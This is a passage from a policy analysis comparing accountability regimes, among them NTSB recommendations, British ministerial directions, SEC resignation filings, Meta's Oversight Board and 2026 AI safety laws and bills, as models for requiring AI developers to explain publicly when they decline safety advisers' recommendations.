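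An AI rule with no one assigned to follow up would probably work more like the coroners' system. Outside evaluators move from one model to the next, and a safety group inside a company can hardly rebut its own chief executive in public. A regulator, or an evaluator with a lasting contract, would have to keep track of the recommendations and the developer's responses. It would also have to work faster than the NTSB, whose disagreement over air tours lasted six years, because a developer may replace a model within months.

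### Whether the duty changes what recipients do

High acceptance rates do not show that a duty to reply makes recipients more willing to act, because there are no published rates from before the duty existed. The NTSB's 2025 figures allow a rough comparison between recipients with the duty and those without it. The Transportation Department must reply by law, and the NTSB closed 27 of its recommendations to the department as acceptable and six as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 82%. For all other recipients, it closed 86 as acceptable and six as unacceptable, a rate of 93%.

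The comparison suggests that the difficulty of a request matters more than whether the law requires an answer. It does not establish that the duty makes recipients stubborn, because the numbers are small and the NTSB often asks regulators for new rules, which take years and must pass a cost-benefit test, while it may ask a manufacturer only to change a manual. De Havilland Canada, for example, revised the maintenance manual for its DHC-3 seaplane after a missing lock ring led to a crash that killed ten people in 2022, and the NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026. The manufacturer had no duty to reply under the American statute, but it had strong reasons to fix the aircraft.

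Some recipients would have acted without a recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 safety actions in 2025, many of them changes that operators made during an investigation. After a train hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles an hour. If the NTSB later recommended something a company had already decided to do, acceptance wouldn't show that the recommendation influenced the company. But investigators can also persuade an operator to make a change before they write any recommendation, and acceptance rates don't capture that influence. Investigators can also raise the rate by not recommending things the recipient is likely to refuse.

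There is even less evidence that coroners' reports save lives. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of reports on mental health and related deaths. The review found that the same concerns recurred year after year and that the preventive effect was unclear, partly because nobody tracks outcomes. Recurring concerns are only weak evidence of failure, since a hospital that fixed a problem would drop out of the reports while others with the same problem kept appearing.

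Influence can also take years to appear. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* offers Wonga, a payday lender, as a possible example. It collapsed in 2018, four years after the death of Kane Sparham-Price came to symbolise the faults of its industry. A fairer test of either regime would need a record of what each recipient had planned before the recommendation arrived, which neither regime collects. An AI developer could record its release plan before its safety group reported, and an auditor could later compare the plan with what the company did.

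## Disclosure triggered by the adviser: ministerial directions and resignation filings

A comply-or-explain rule works only if somebody reports the refusal, and under the sample clause that person is the chief executive who refused. British companies, which also report on themselves, left some departures from the code unexplained. In some regimes, the adviser's objection or resignation triggers disclosure instead. In British government departments, a senior official who objects to a spending plan must ask the minister for a written order to carry it out. American securities law requires a listed company to file a report when a director resigns over a disagreement, and lets the director dispute the company's account.

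### How a ministerial direction works

The top civil servant in a British department, the permanent secretary, is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. As permanent secretary, the official serves the minister. As accounting officer, the same person must judge the minister's plans against four tests, which HM Treasury's *Accounting Officer Assessments* (2023) defines roughly as follows:

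- **Regularity:** the plan has a legal basis, authority from Parliament and the Treasury, and room in the budget.
- **Propriety:** it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's control over spending.
- **Value for money:** it is good value for the public finances as a whole, compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time.

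If a plan fails a test, the accounting officer first tries to resolve the problem with the minister. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Civil Service World that "a long period of vigorous argument" follows. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer should ask for a formal written direction, according to the government's collection of *Ministerial Directions*. The minister signs an instruction to proceed and takes responsibility for the spending, and the accounting officer carries out the instruction.

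Copies go to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who can decide to investigate. The Comptroller heads the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament. Since 2011 departments have had to publish directions, normally no later than their next annual accounts, unless the matter must stay confidential. If it must, the accounting officer shows the papers to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, and the parliamentary committee that covers the department. The public may not learn that a confidential direction exists. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026), a Treasury minister declined to say whether there had been any since July 2024.

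Officials draft both the request for a direction and the direction itself, according to *Ministerial Directions – Examples*, which gives them some control over how the record describes their objection. They also know at once if the minister has not signed. The sample clause lets a chief executive explain a refusal afterwards, but an equivalent of the ministerial direction would require a signature before the company released the model.

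### An objection that proved right: Kids Company

In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer advised that a proposed £3 million grant to Kids Company, a charity that supported young people, was unlikely to be value for money. The officer asked for a ministerial direction, and the minister gave one. The charity closed and filed for insolvency shortly after receiving the grant, according to the National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016).

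The official was right that the money was at risk, although the charity's collapse had more than one cause. A High Court judge found in 2021 that the charity would probably have survived if unfounded allegations of sexual assault had not emerged in the summer it collapsed.

The direction also came late. Kids Company received £42 million from seven departments over 15 years, and officials had worried about its finances for well over a decade. In 2013 the Department for Education's accounting officer commissioned a paper on the public-interest case for continuing to fund it, but did not ask for a direction. In April 2015 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer considered asking for one on a £4.3 million payment but decided it was unnecessary. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that accounting officers across government had "failed to stand up to ministers". None of these earlier doubts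 became public through the direction system, because no official had formally objected.

### A defensible overruling: the Landsbanki guarantee

When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in 2008, a minister directed that the government guarantee its British depositors in full. The National Audit Office puts the value of that direction at £3.4 billion, more than almost any other since 1990. The government paid depositors £4.5 billion and by January 2016 had recovered £4.6 billion from the bank's estate and litigation. A larger direction in 2009 set up the Asset Protection Scheme, which insured banks against losses on their assets. The scheme closed in 2012 without paying out anything.

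A good result does not prove that a decision was sound. Nobody could be sure in 2008 how much of the money would come back, and the government had to do without it for years. But a minister could reasonably accept a large, uncertain cost to stop savers at other banks from panicking. An accounting officer who could not show that the guarantee met the tests was also right to ask for a direction. The Institute for Government found that most directions are given for "entirely legitimate reasons".

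Ministers justify overruling officials partly by their democratic mandate. In 2010 the permanent secretary Peter Housden objected that creating new unitary councils in Devon, Norfolk and Suffolk would be poor value for money. According to the Institute for Government, the minister, John Denham, overruled him and later argued that democracy would be pointless if ministers could not decide that civil servants were wrong. An AI developer's chief executive has no such mandate from the people a model might harm, so the company's published reasons would have to do more to justify rejecting a safety recommendation.

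### Whether officials hesitate to ask

Few of the most troubled government projects led to a ministerial direction between 1990 and 2015. About half of the directions in that period involved less than £20 million, while the average project in the government's major projects portfolio was worth £2.6 billion. No accounting officer asked for a direction on FiReControl, a plan to replace local fire control rooms with regional centres. The government cancelled it in 2010 after wasting at least £469 million. The National Audit Office also cites an £11.4 billion NHS computer programme and a farm subsidy payment scheme as cases where clear warnings led to no direction.

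In 2013 the Institute for Government pointed out that officials had not asked for any ministerial directions since the 2010 election, although government reviewers had given 31 of 191 major projects one of their two worst ratings. A bad rating doesn't prove that an accounting officer should have objected, because a plan can look sound at the start and go wrong later. But at least one of the 31 probably looked doubtful when the official approved it.

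Officials have personal reasons not to challenge ministers. Lord Butler, Cabinet Secretary from 1988 to 1998, said that asking for a direction was "almost like the nuclear weapon". Since 2014 the prime minister has been able to choose permanent secretaries from a list of suitable candidates. The National Audit Office found that civil servants thought challenging ministers would damage their careers. Permanent secretaries' performance objectives also emphasised ministers' priorities more than accounting officer duties.

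However, an accounting officer who doesn't ask for a direction also takes a risk, because approving a plan means personally vouching for it, and they may have to defend it before the Public Accounts Committee. The Institute for Government noticed that directions peaked in the two years before the 2010 election, and suggested that permanent secretaries had become more careful ahead of a change of government. The financial crisis is another possible explanation, since it led to some unusual spending in those years.

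Advisers at AI developers would have less protection. OpenAI's management chooses the members of its Safety Advisory Group, and no outside committee can later ask them why they did not object. A stricter duty to report might help. Chief finance officers in English local government must by law report publicly on unlawful or unaffordable spending, so a council leader has less reason to treat the report as a personal attack.

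### Whether directions have become routine

Ministerial directions used to be rare. The Institute for Government's *Sense of direction* counted 55 between 1990 and February 2015, or about two a year. The National Audit Office counted 62 up to the end of 2015, 77% of them requested on value-for-money grounds. Figures for the early 1990s may be too low, because until December 1994 departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity, according to the prime minister in Hansard (1999), the parliamentary record.

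The number of ministerial directions then rose, with seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. By April 2024 ministers had issued 104 since 1990, a quarter of them from 2020 to 2022. Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. In six published that June, the business secretary, Alok Sharma, overrode officials' doubts about value for money. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, accepts that a crisis may justify such numbers but warns against continuing to issue so many.

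Some directions involve no disagreement. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’* reported that, before Brexit, the Treasury told permanent secretaries to seek directions when they were unsure whether Parliament had authorised spending on preparations. These directions provided legal cover for work that officials may well have supported. A rise in the number of directions is therefore weak evidence that ministers have become more willing to ignore advice. A count of declined safety recommendations would have the same problem unless it separated disputes from formalities.

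Francis Maude, the minister then responsible for civil service reform, wanted officials to feel freer to ask for directions and ministers to be more relaxed about giving them. If requests were more common, each one would probably do less damage to the official's relationship with the minister. But a minister who signs a direction every few weeks may give each one less thought.

### How often the threat alone changes a plan

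An official who mentions a possible direction may persuade the minister to drop or improve the plan, and then there is no direction to publish. Durrant writes that ministers normally pursue other options when officials warn them that a policy may be poor value or hard to carry out. No one knows how often this happens. The Treasury told the National Audit Office that it kept no record of cases in which an accounting officer raised concerns but did not ask for a direction.

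One documented example is the 2015 sale of the government's 40% stake in the rail company Eurostar for £585.1 million. After the first round of bids, the Treasury's accounting officer was not convinced that the sale was good value and said he had to work out whether he would need a ministerial direction. His staff set up a panel to challenge the plan and wrote fuller assessments of its value, and he was then content for the sale to proceed. The National Audit Office later judged the sale value for money, though it noted risks such as the tight timetable.

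The possibility of a direction led officials to do more analysis, although they might have done some of it anyway, and the sale went ahead. This is some support for the premise that managers take more care when they may have to disclose a refusal. Outsiders learned of the accounting officer's doubts only because auditors examined the Treasury's internal papers, so published directions are a poor measure of the system's value. The National Audit Office accepted that discussions about possible directions could have an "invisible" good influence, but still concluded that officials were not using the power effectively. An AI developer could keep a confidential log of objections that its advisers withdrew, with the reason for each, and let an auditor read it.

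Directions also cover only spending. In 2020 Jonathan Jones, the head of the government's legal service, resigned over a bill that would break international law. A member of the House of Lords then proposed extending directions to policy, but the government refused, according to Civil Service World's *Minister rejects call for written directions to be expanded to policy*. An official whose objection isn't about spending therefore has no formal way to put it on the public record without resigning.

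### Directors who resign over a disagreement

In the United States, a listed company must report a director's departure within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for announcing major events to investors. If the director resigned because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also briefly describe the circumstances under Item 5.02 of the form and give the director a copy. The director may dispute the description in a letter, which the company must file within two business days of receiving it.

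Companies very rarely report a disagreement. Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 3,825 filings on departures from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between 2016 and 2024. Only four, or about 0.1%, disclosed a disagreement. The rate for directors is higher, because those four filings covered 12 directors and the total includes senior executives' departures, which come under somewhat different requirements. They cite an earlier study by Bar-Hava and colleagues that found a rate of about 1.6% for 2004 to 2012.

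Most directors presumably leave for ordinary reasons, so a low rate alone does not show that companies hide disputes. Eckstein and Granov support that suspicion with individual cases. When the investor Peter Thiel left the board of Meta in 2022, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement, but newspapers later reported that he had confronted its chief executive about the focus on virtual reality. Thiel may have left for another reason. Investors learned little even from the disagreements that companies did disclose. Six directors of the energy company Williams resigned in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive, and The Wall Street Journal reported their departure the day before the company's filing.

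The company writes the first account of a director's resignation, and the director has good reasons not to correct it. Other boards may avoid someone with a reputation for making trouble, and the director may fear being sued for leaving. In a 2013 case about Puda Coal, three independent directors had resigned after learning that the chairman had taken most of the company's assets. Their resignations left him as the only director. A Delaware court refused to dismiss the shareholders' claim that the three had breached their duties by quitting.

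### Auditors, and the cost of waiting for a departure

Item 304 of Regulation S-K, another American disclosure rule, applies when a listed company changes its auditor. The company must disclose serious disagreements with the departing auditor about accounting, financial disclosure or the scope of the audit from its last two financial years and the months since then. A disagreement counts as serious if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had it not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter.

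This rule covers more than Item 5.02 because a company must report a serious disagreement with its auditor even if the company gave way and the auditor was satisfied, and even if the auditor left for an unrelated reason. An AI rule on the same pattern would reveal some of the warnings that management heeded, which neither ministerial directions nor a list of refusals would do. Eckstein and Granov did not study auditors, so the very low rate they found for directors may not apply here.

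Both American rules require disclosure only when someone leaves, so an adviser who objects and stays triggers none. A director who resigns in protest gives up a vote on later decisions, and the company loses someone willing to object. Advisers may also have mixed reasons for leaving, which makes it easy for a company to report the departure as ordinary.

At an AI developer, disclosure could also come too late. If the hypothetical safety group's request for a month's delay became public only when a member resigned over the refusal, the model would probably already be on sale. Even then, Item 5.02 would not require the company to explain, because companies must describe a disagreement only when it involves a director, and safety group members are usually employees.

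## Meta's public answers to its Oversight Board

Members of Meta's Oversight Board publish their advice, get a public answer to it, and stay on after a disagreement. No law required Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, to agree to this. The company announced the Board in 2018, amid anger over hate speech, disinformation and arbitrary removals of posts, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020.

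Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, whose ruling on that post binds the company. The Board received about 558,000 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, so most users can benefit from its work only through its recommendations for changing Meta's policies and systems. The Board makes these recommendations alongside its rulings or when Meta asks for advice on a policy. Meta may decline them, but its *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated in June 2026, commits the company to answering each one publicly within 60 days.

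### How Meta answers and how the Board checks

Meta gives each answer one of five labels:

- Implementing in full: Meta agrees and has done or will do what the Board recommended.
- Implementing in part: Meta agrees with the overall aim and has done or will do related work.
- Assessing feasibility: Meta has not yet decided.
- Work Meta already does: Meta considers that its existing work deals with the matter.
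- No further action: Meta will not do it, because it is not feasible or because Meta disagrees about how to reach the goal.

The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains how the Board grades these answers. The Board checks whether Meta addressed every part of the recommendation, gave a concrete timeline and committed to action. An answer that does all three is "comprehensive", and one that does only one or none is "not comprehensive". A well-argued refusal will therefore usually get the lowest grade, because it neither commits to action nor gives a timeline. Unlike the NTSB, the Board has no label for a refusal it finds persuasive.

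The Board separately tracks what Meta does afterwards and counts a recommendation as implemented only if published information shows that it was. Many recommendations include a test of completion, such as a figure that Meta must publish. Such a test might have prevented the disagreement between OpenAI and METR over how much of METR's advice OpenAI had followed.

### Two counts of the same advice

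The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* gives the status, on 18 August 2025, of the 317 recommendations it had made since January 2021.

| The Board's classification | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
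| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The other two were probably still awaiting Meta's first answer. At about the same time, Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* that it had committed to implementing or exploring 81% of 309 recommendations. The latest figure, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), is 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025.

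Meta's figure includes promises and unfinished feasibility studies. The Board could confirm from published information that Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 recommendations, or about a third.

Meta and the Board also disagree about when a recommendation is complete. Meta marks one "complete" once it has done what its own answer promised, which may be less than the Board asked for. For example, the Board wanted Meta to give quick access to its Content Library, a tool for studying public posts, to researchers who had used an earlier tool, CrowdTangle. The Board would count this as done once Meta shared a full list of those researchers and how long each had waited, with at least 75% admitted within three weeks. Meta built a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete in its report for the second half of 2025.

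The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could do their work with the new tool. Meta marked that recommendation complete too, although its update describes continuing conversations with users and a public log of changes, but no survey. In both cases Meta had promised only partial implementation, so the label "complete" is consistent with its definition. However, a reader who saw only the label would probably think Meta had done more of what the Board asked than it had.

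The Board's own summaries can also be generous to Meta. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, which marked the Board's first five years, credits Meta with implementing 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report's similar figure of 74% included work in progress and work that Meta said it already did. Advisers also have a reason to overstate their influence, since a high figure makes their work look worthwhile.

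### Refusals by another name

Meta now rarely rejects recommendations outright. Its table lists 38 that it answered between 25 July 2025 and 5 June 2026. It was implementing six in full and 13 in part, and it classed five as work it already did. It was assessing the feasibility of another 13 and had declined only one, a proposal for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content.

Of the 17 recommendations on that list that Meta answered in 2025, ten were still under feasibility assessment in June 2026, at least six months after the 60-day deadline. Some of these may need long technical studies, but others would only require Meta to publish an explanation of an existing rule. A company can meet a response deadline by saying that it has not decided, and it then has no refusal to explain.

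Between the Oversight Board's 2023 and 2024 annual reports, its count of recommendations that Meta had declined fell from 47 to 46, while its count of those Meta had omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26. A company reframes a recommendation when it responds to a somewhat different proposal. The sample clause for AI developers would apply when a company "decides not to follow" a recommendation, so it would need a date after which an undecided recommendation counts as declined.

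### An adopted recommendation: the word "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word that roughly means "martyr", though it has other uses and is not always praise. Meta used to remove posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it assumed the writer was glorifying them. The word led to more removals under Meta's content rules than any other. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to allow the word unless the post contained signals of violence or otherwise praised someone on the list.

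Meta adopted most of this advice. The Board's data team then compared posts from March through August 2024, before the change, with posts from October 2024 through April 2025. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

The policy change probably accounts for some of this rise, but the comparison has no control group. People may also have used the word more often because Israeli forces killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024. The Board has a somewhat better measurement for a slogan against Iran's supreme leader, which Meta began to allow during protests after the Board objected to its removal. Instagram posts with the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, though protests can make a slogan more popular regardless of the rules.

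### A declined recommendation: marking protected accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts an extra review before Meta removes them, including posts by politicians, news organisations and business partners on a special list. It is meant to prevent embarrassing or harmful mistakes, but a post that breaks the rules can stay up while it waits for review. The Board gave Meta advice on the programme in December 2022. Of the 33 numbered recommendations Meta answered, it agreed to implement 12 in full and 15 in part, said it would assess the feasibility of one, and declined five.

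In one of the five, the Board asked Meta to publicly mark listed accounts belonging to state actors, political candidates, media organisations, business partners or other public figures included for commercial reasons. Meta replied that a mark would show attackers which accounts to target and would encourage more false reports, adding to the backlog of reviews. It also feared that drawing attention to the protection would lead some people to exploit it and post more harmful content.

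This refusal was informative because it described specific harms the proposal could cause, which a critic can answer. For instance, a critic could point out that a president's account is an obvious target with or without a mark, and that Meta already published the categories of accounts it enrolled. Meta gave no figures on attacks or false reports, and did not explain why it couldn't mark at least the politicians. It also relied on the same reasoning to decline two related recommendations and to limit its answer to another.

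Meta explained one of its other two refusals better than the other. The Board wanted a process through which users could apply for protection. Meta objected that people would abuse it, and offered to work with civil society groups on nominations instead. When the Board asked for figures on the harm done by posts that stayed up during review, Meta mainly pointed to its existing reports and said, without explaining why, that it had no plans to publish that type of data.

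Before the 2026 American midterm elections, Meta wrongly removed the Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement. The Oversight Board (2026) said in October that it was unclear why the movement's accounts were not in the cross-check programme. If Meta had accepted the proposal to take applications for the programme, the organisers could have asked for protection beforehand, though Meta might have turned them down.

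### Decisions that Meta does not put to the Board

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's largest change to moderation in years. Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, which users write to add context to misleading posts. It also loosened its hate speech rules and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no data on error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

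Meta had not asked for the Board's advice first, so it had no recommendation to decline, and its promise to explain refusals did not apply to a decision that affected billions of people. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported that the Board criticised the changes as hasty. The Board could not formally address them until April 2025, when it ruled on individual posts and made 17 recommendations related to the overhaul.

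By then the new rules were in force. One recommendation asked Meta to identify how these rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and to reduce those risks, and another asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate speech policy. In June 2026, 17 months after the announcement, Meta was still assessing the feasibility of both.

Meta consulted the Board before expanding Community Notes abroad, but on the narrower question of what to consider when choosing countries. It had already dropped fact-checking in the United States. The Board advised caution in places with repressive governments, disinformation networks or high-risk elections. In September 2026 Meta announced a test in 16 Latin American countries and said it wanted Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking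 with Community Notes* (2026).

The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed Meta's decision to follow its advice and test before a wider launch. But it had not received the first report it requested on how Meta would judge the risks in each country, and it urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking. The Board's co-chairs made these points in a public statement rather than a formal recommendation, so the 60-day promise apparently doesn't cover them.

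The sample clause has the same gap, because it applies only after an adviser has made a written recommendation. A developer could ask its safety group whether a model's filters were adequate, but never ask whether to train the model. It would then have to explain rejecting advice on minor matters, but not its largest decisions. A rule could close the gap by listing decisions that a developer must put to its adviser, or by letting the adviser make recommendations on any safety matter without being asked.

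### Money and information

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has committed if it dislikes a ruling, and Board members serve fixed terms. These arrangements protect the Board from punishment for a particular decision, but Meta could still stop contributing in the future. The latest contribution the Board has reported, $30 million in 2024, funds it through 2027. The Board has also made budget cuts.

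Meta also holds most of the information the Board needs. In 2021 the Board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, and in its five-year report the Board said it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board called on Meta to publish measures of how well its election work had succeeded. In October 2026 the Board was still waiting for them, and Meta was still citing totals such as the number of accounts it had removed. Without measures of success, neither the Board nor the public can easily tell whether Meta's other election reforms have worked.

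### Whether the Board is a shield

Critics say the Board shields Meta by letting it point to independent experts when someone questions its conduct, while the company keeps control of the decisions that matter most to its business. Meta does use the Board in its public relations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says regulators are increasingly looking to the Board as a model. Dawn quotes a critic who thinks the Board has too little power and moves too slowly.

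The Board has nevertheless changed how Meta treats its users. In 2025, Meta followed its advice and began letting people avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly three million users started the exercise in three months, and more than 80% of them, over two million people, finished it and avoided a penalty. Because the option was new, this effect is easier to attribute to the Board's advice than a rise in posts. Turner also reports that Meta told more users when it had removed their posts after a government complaint. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

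These reforms matter to users, but they probably required little sacrifice from Meta and fit its stated aim of removing fewer posts by mistake. They do not show that the Board can persuade Meta to act against its commercial or political interests. The January 2025 overhaul is better evidence on that point, and it supports the critics' view.

The Board keeps returning to subjects on which Meta has refused or delayed action. Four months after Meta declined to write separate rules for AI-generated content, the Board called the company's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

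By the Board's fifth anniversary, no other social media platform had accepted similar oversight or worked with the Board, though some people had hoped that others would when Meta set it up.

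## AI laws, evaluator contracts and proposals that come close to the rule

Meta answers its Oversight Board because it promised to. Legislators could require AI developers to answer their safety advisers, and in 2026 some legislators took steps toward this. Illinois passed a law under which outside auditors can make recommendations to developers. A bill in Congress would make the largest developers tell a licensed verifier what they were doing about its advice. Neither measure would require a developer to explain publicly why it had declined a recommendation. The closest match to the sample clause is a proposal by a group of researchers, which has no legal force.

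### Illinois's audits and other enacted rules

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each of these companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements for its framework and its published reports. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result.

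If the auditor finds material departures from those requirements, the audit report must describe each one and explain the rationale for it. The report must also include any recommendations for improving compliance. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The duty to explain departures resembles the one in the British governance code, except that an outsider writes the explanation. An auditor has less reason than the company to offer boilerplate, though it will probably have to ask managers for their reasons.

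The Act does not require developers to respond to the auditor's recommendations. A developer can publish the report and follow none of the advice without explaining why. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but violations are failures such as skipping the audit, not publishing a required document or breaking the company's own framework. If a recommendation concerned a broken promise in the framework, the developer would have to keep the promise or risk a penalty, but it could choose a different remedy from the auditor's without giving a reason.

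These recommendations would also be narrower than a safety group's advice. In the hypothetical case, an auditor could object to the filters only if the company's framework had promised stronger ones for such a model. The audit is also annual, so it might not take place before the release, which was two weeks away. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it need not publish what they recommended.

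Illinois does require reasons for some other decisions. A developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows. The Act also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have followed all its advisers' recommendations, but probably not by never mentioning them. German courts make a similar distinction for governance declarations.

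Employees are more likely than auditors to get an answer. Large developers must give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must tell the person who made the report every month how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses.

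Members of the hypothetical safety group could use this channel after the chief executive refused the delay. They could also go to the Attorney General or the state's emergency management agency, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. But the monthly update only has to cover what the company has done, so the company would not have to explain doing nothing. The public would not see the update either. Staff would also need to believe in good faith that the release posed a danger of that size. Someone who only thought the filters needed more work might not meet that standard.

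Illinois used the same core template as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law has a similar anonymous channel with monthly updates. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the independent audit as unique to Illinois, but Capitol News Illinois reported that New York's version required a single audit when a developer became large enough to qualify. On either account, auditors have fewer occasions to make recommendations in California and New York than in Illinois. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for qualified independent evaluators to test models, and it discourages retaliation against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. Its signatories send their full risk reports to the EU's AI Office and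 can choose to publish only summaries. No provision of the European code or of the California and New York laws is known to require developers to explain publicly when they decline an evaluator's recommendation.

### The FRONTIER Act's confidential answers

The U.S. House bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a much fuller exchange between adviser and developer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. They developed it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day. As of early September, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page on the legislative tracker LegiScan listed no further action.

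The bill's strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess its safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The verifier would judge whether the expected benefits of the company's models outweighed their catastrophic risks. It would cover both released models and those used only internally, and would report at least every six months.

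After each assessment, the two sides would follow a timetable:

- The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The report includes any corrective actions that the verifier considers necessary.
- Within 14 days, the developer gives the verifier a written description of what it has done or intends to do to implement those actions.
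- Within seven more days, the verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether this is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion. By the same deadline, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

Sending the report to managers and the government at the same time would stop managers from withholding unwelcome advice. Like the NTSB's grades, the verifier's opinion would let someone other than the developer decide whether the response was good enough. The exchange would take about a month, whereas an NTSB dispute can last years. A developer could still release a model during that month, because the timetable does not put the release on hold.

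The bill requires the developer to describe its actions to implement the recommendations, but not to give reasons for refusing one. A developer that rejected a recommendation could apparently write that it planned no action. The verifier would then probably call the response inadequate, and the Under Secretary would learn of that opinion but not necessarily of the company's reasons. The Under Secretary could require those reasons by regulation, since the bill allows regulations that add to the information required in the developer's report.

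The public would learn less than the government, because the duty to publish covers the verifier's original report but not the developer's reply or the verifier's opinion of that reply. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. Readers might therefore see a recommendation but never learn whether the developer followed it. The same could happen with the external reviews that Anthropic's own policy provides for.

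A developer could also redact the recommendation. The bill allows redactions that are reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last category might cover advice to strengthen a particular filter. The developer would have to describe and justify its redactions, and the Under Secretary could review any that federal or participating state officials considered too broad. The bill does not give the verifier or the public a right to demand that review.

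The follow-up procedure is stronger. If a developer promised new filters and failed to install them, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that the developer's earlier account was no longer accurate. The developer would then have seven days to reply to the verifier and 21 days to send its response to the Under Secretary, with the verifier's opinion. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether the developer had carried out earlier recommendations. The sample clause has no such checks, so a chief executive who accepted a recommendation and then neglected it would not have to explain why.

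Declining a recommendation would not by itself break the proposed law, but a developer that failed to answer the verifier, or misled the Under Secretary in its report, could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could follow it with a renewable 90-day final order. The NTSB has no comparable way to ground an aircraft whose operator ignores its advice, since it depends on the FAA or Congress to act.

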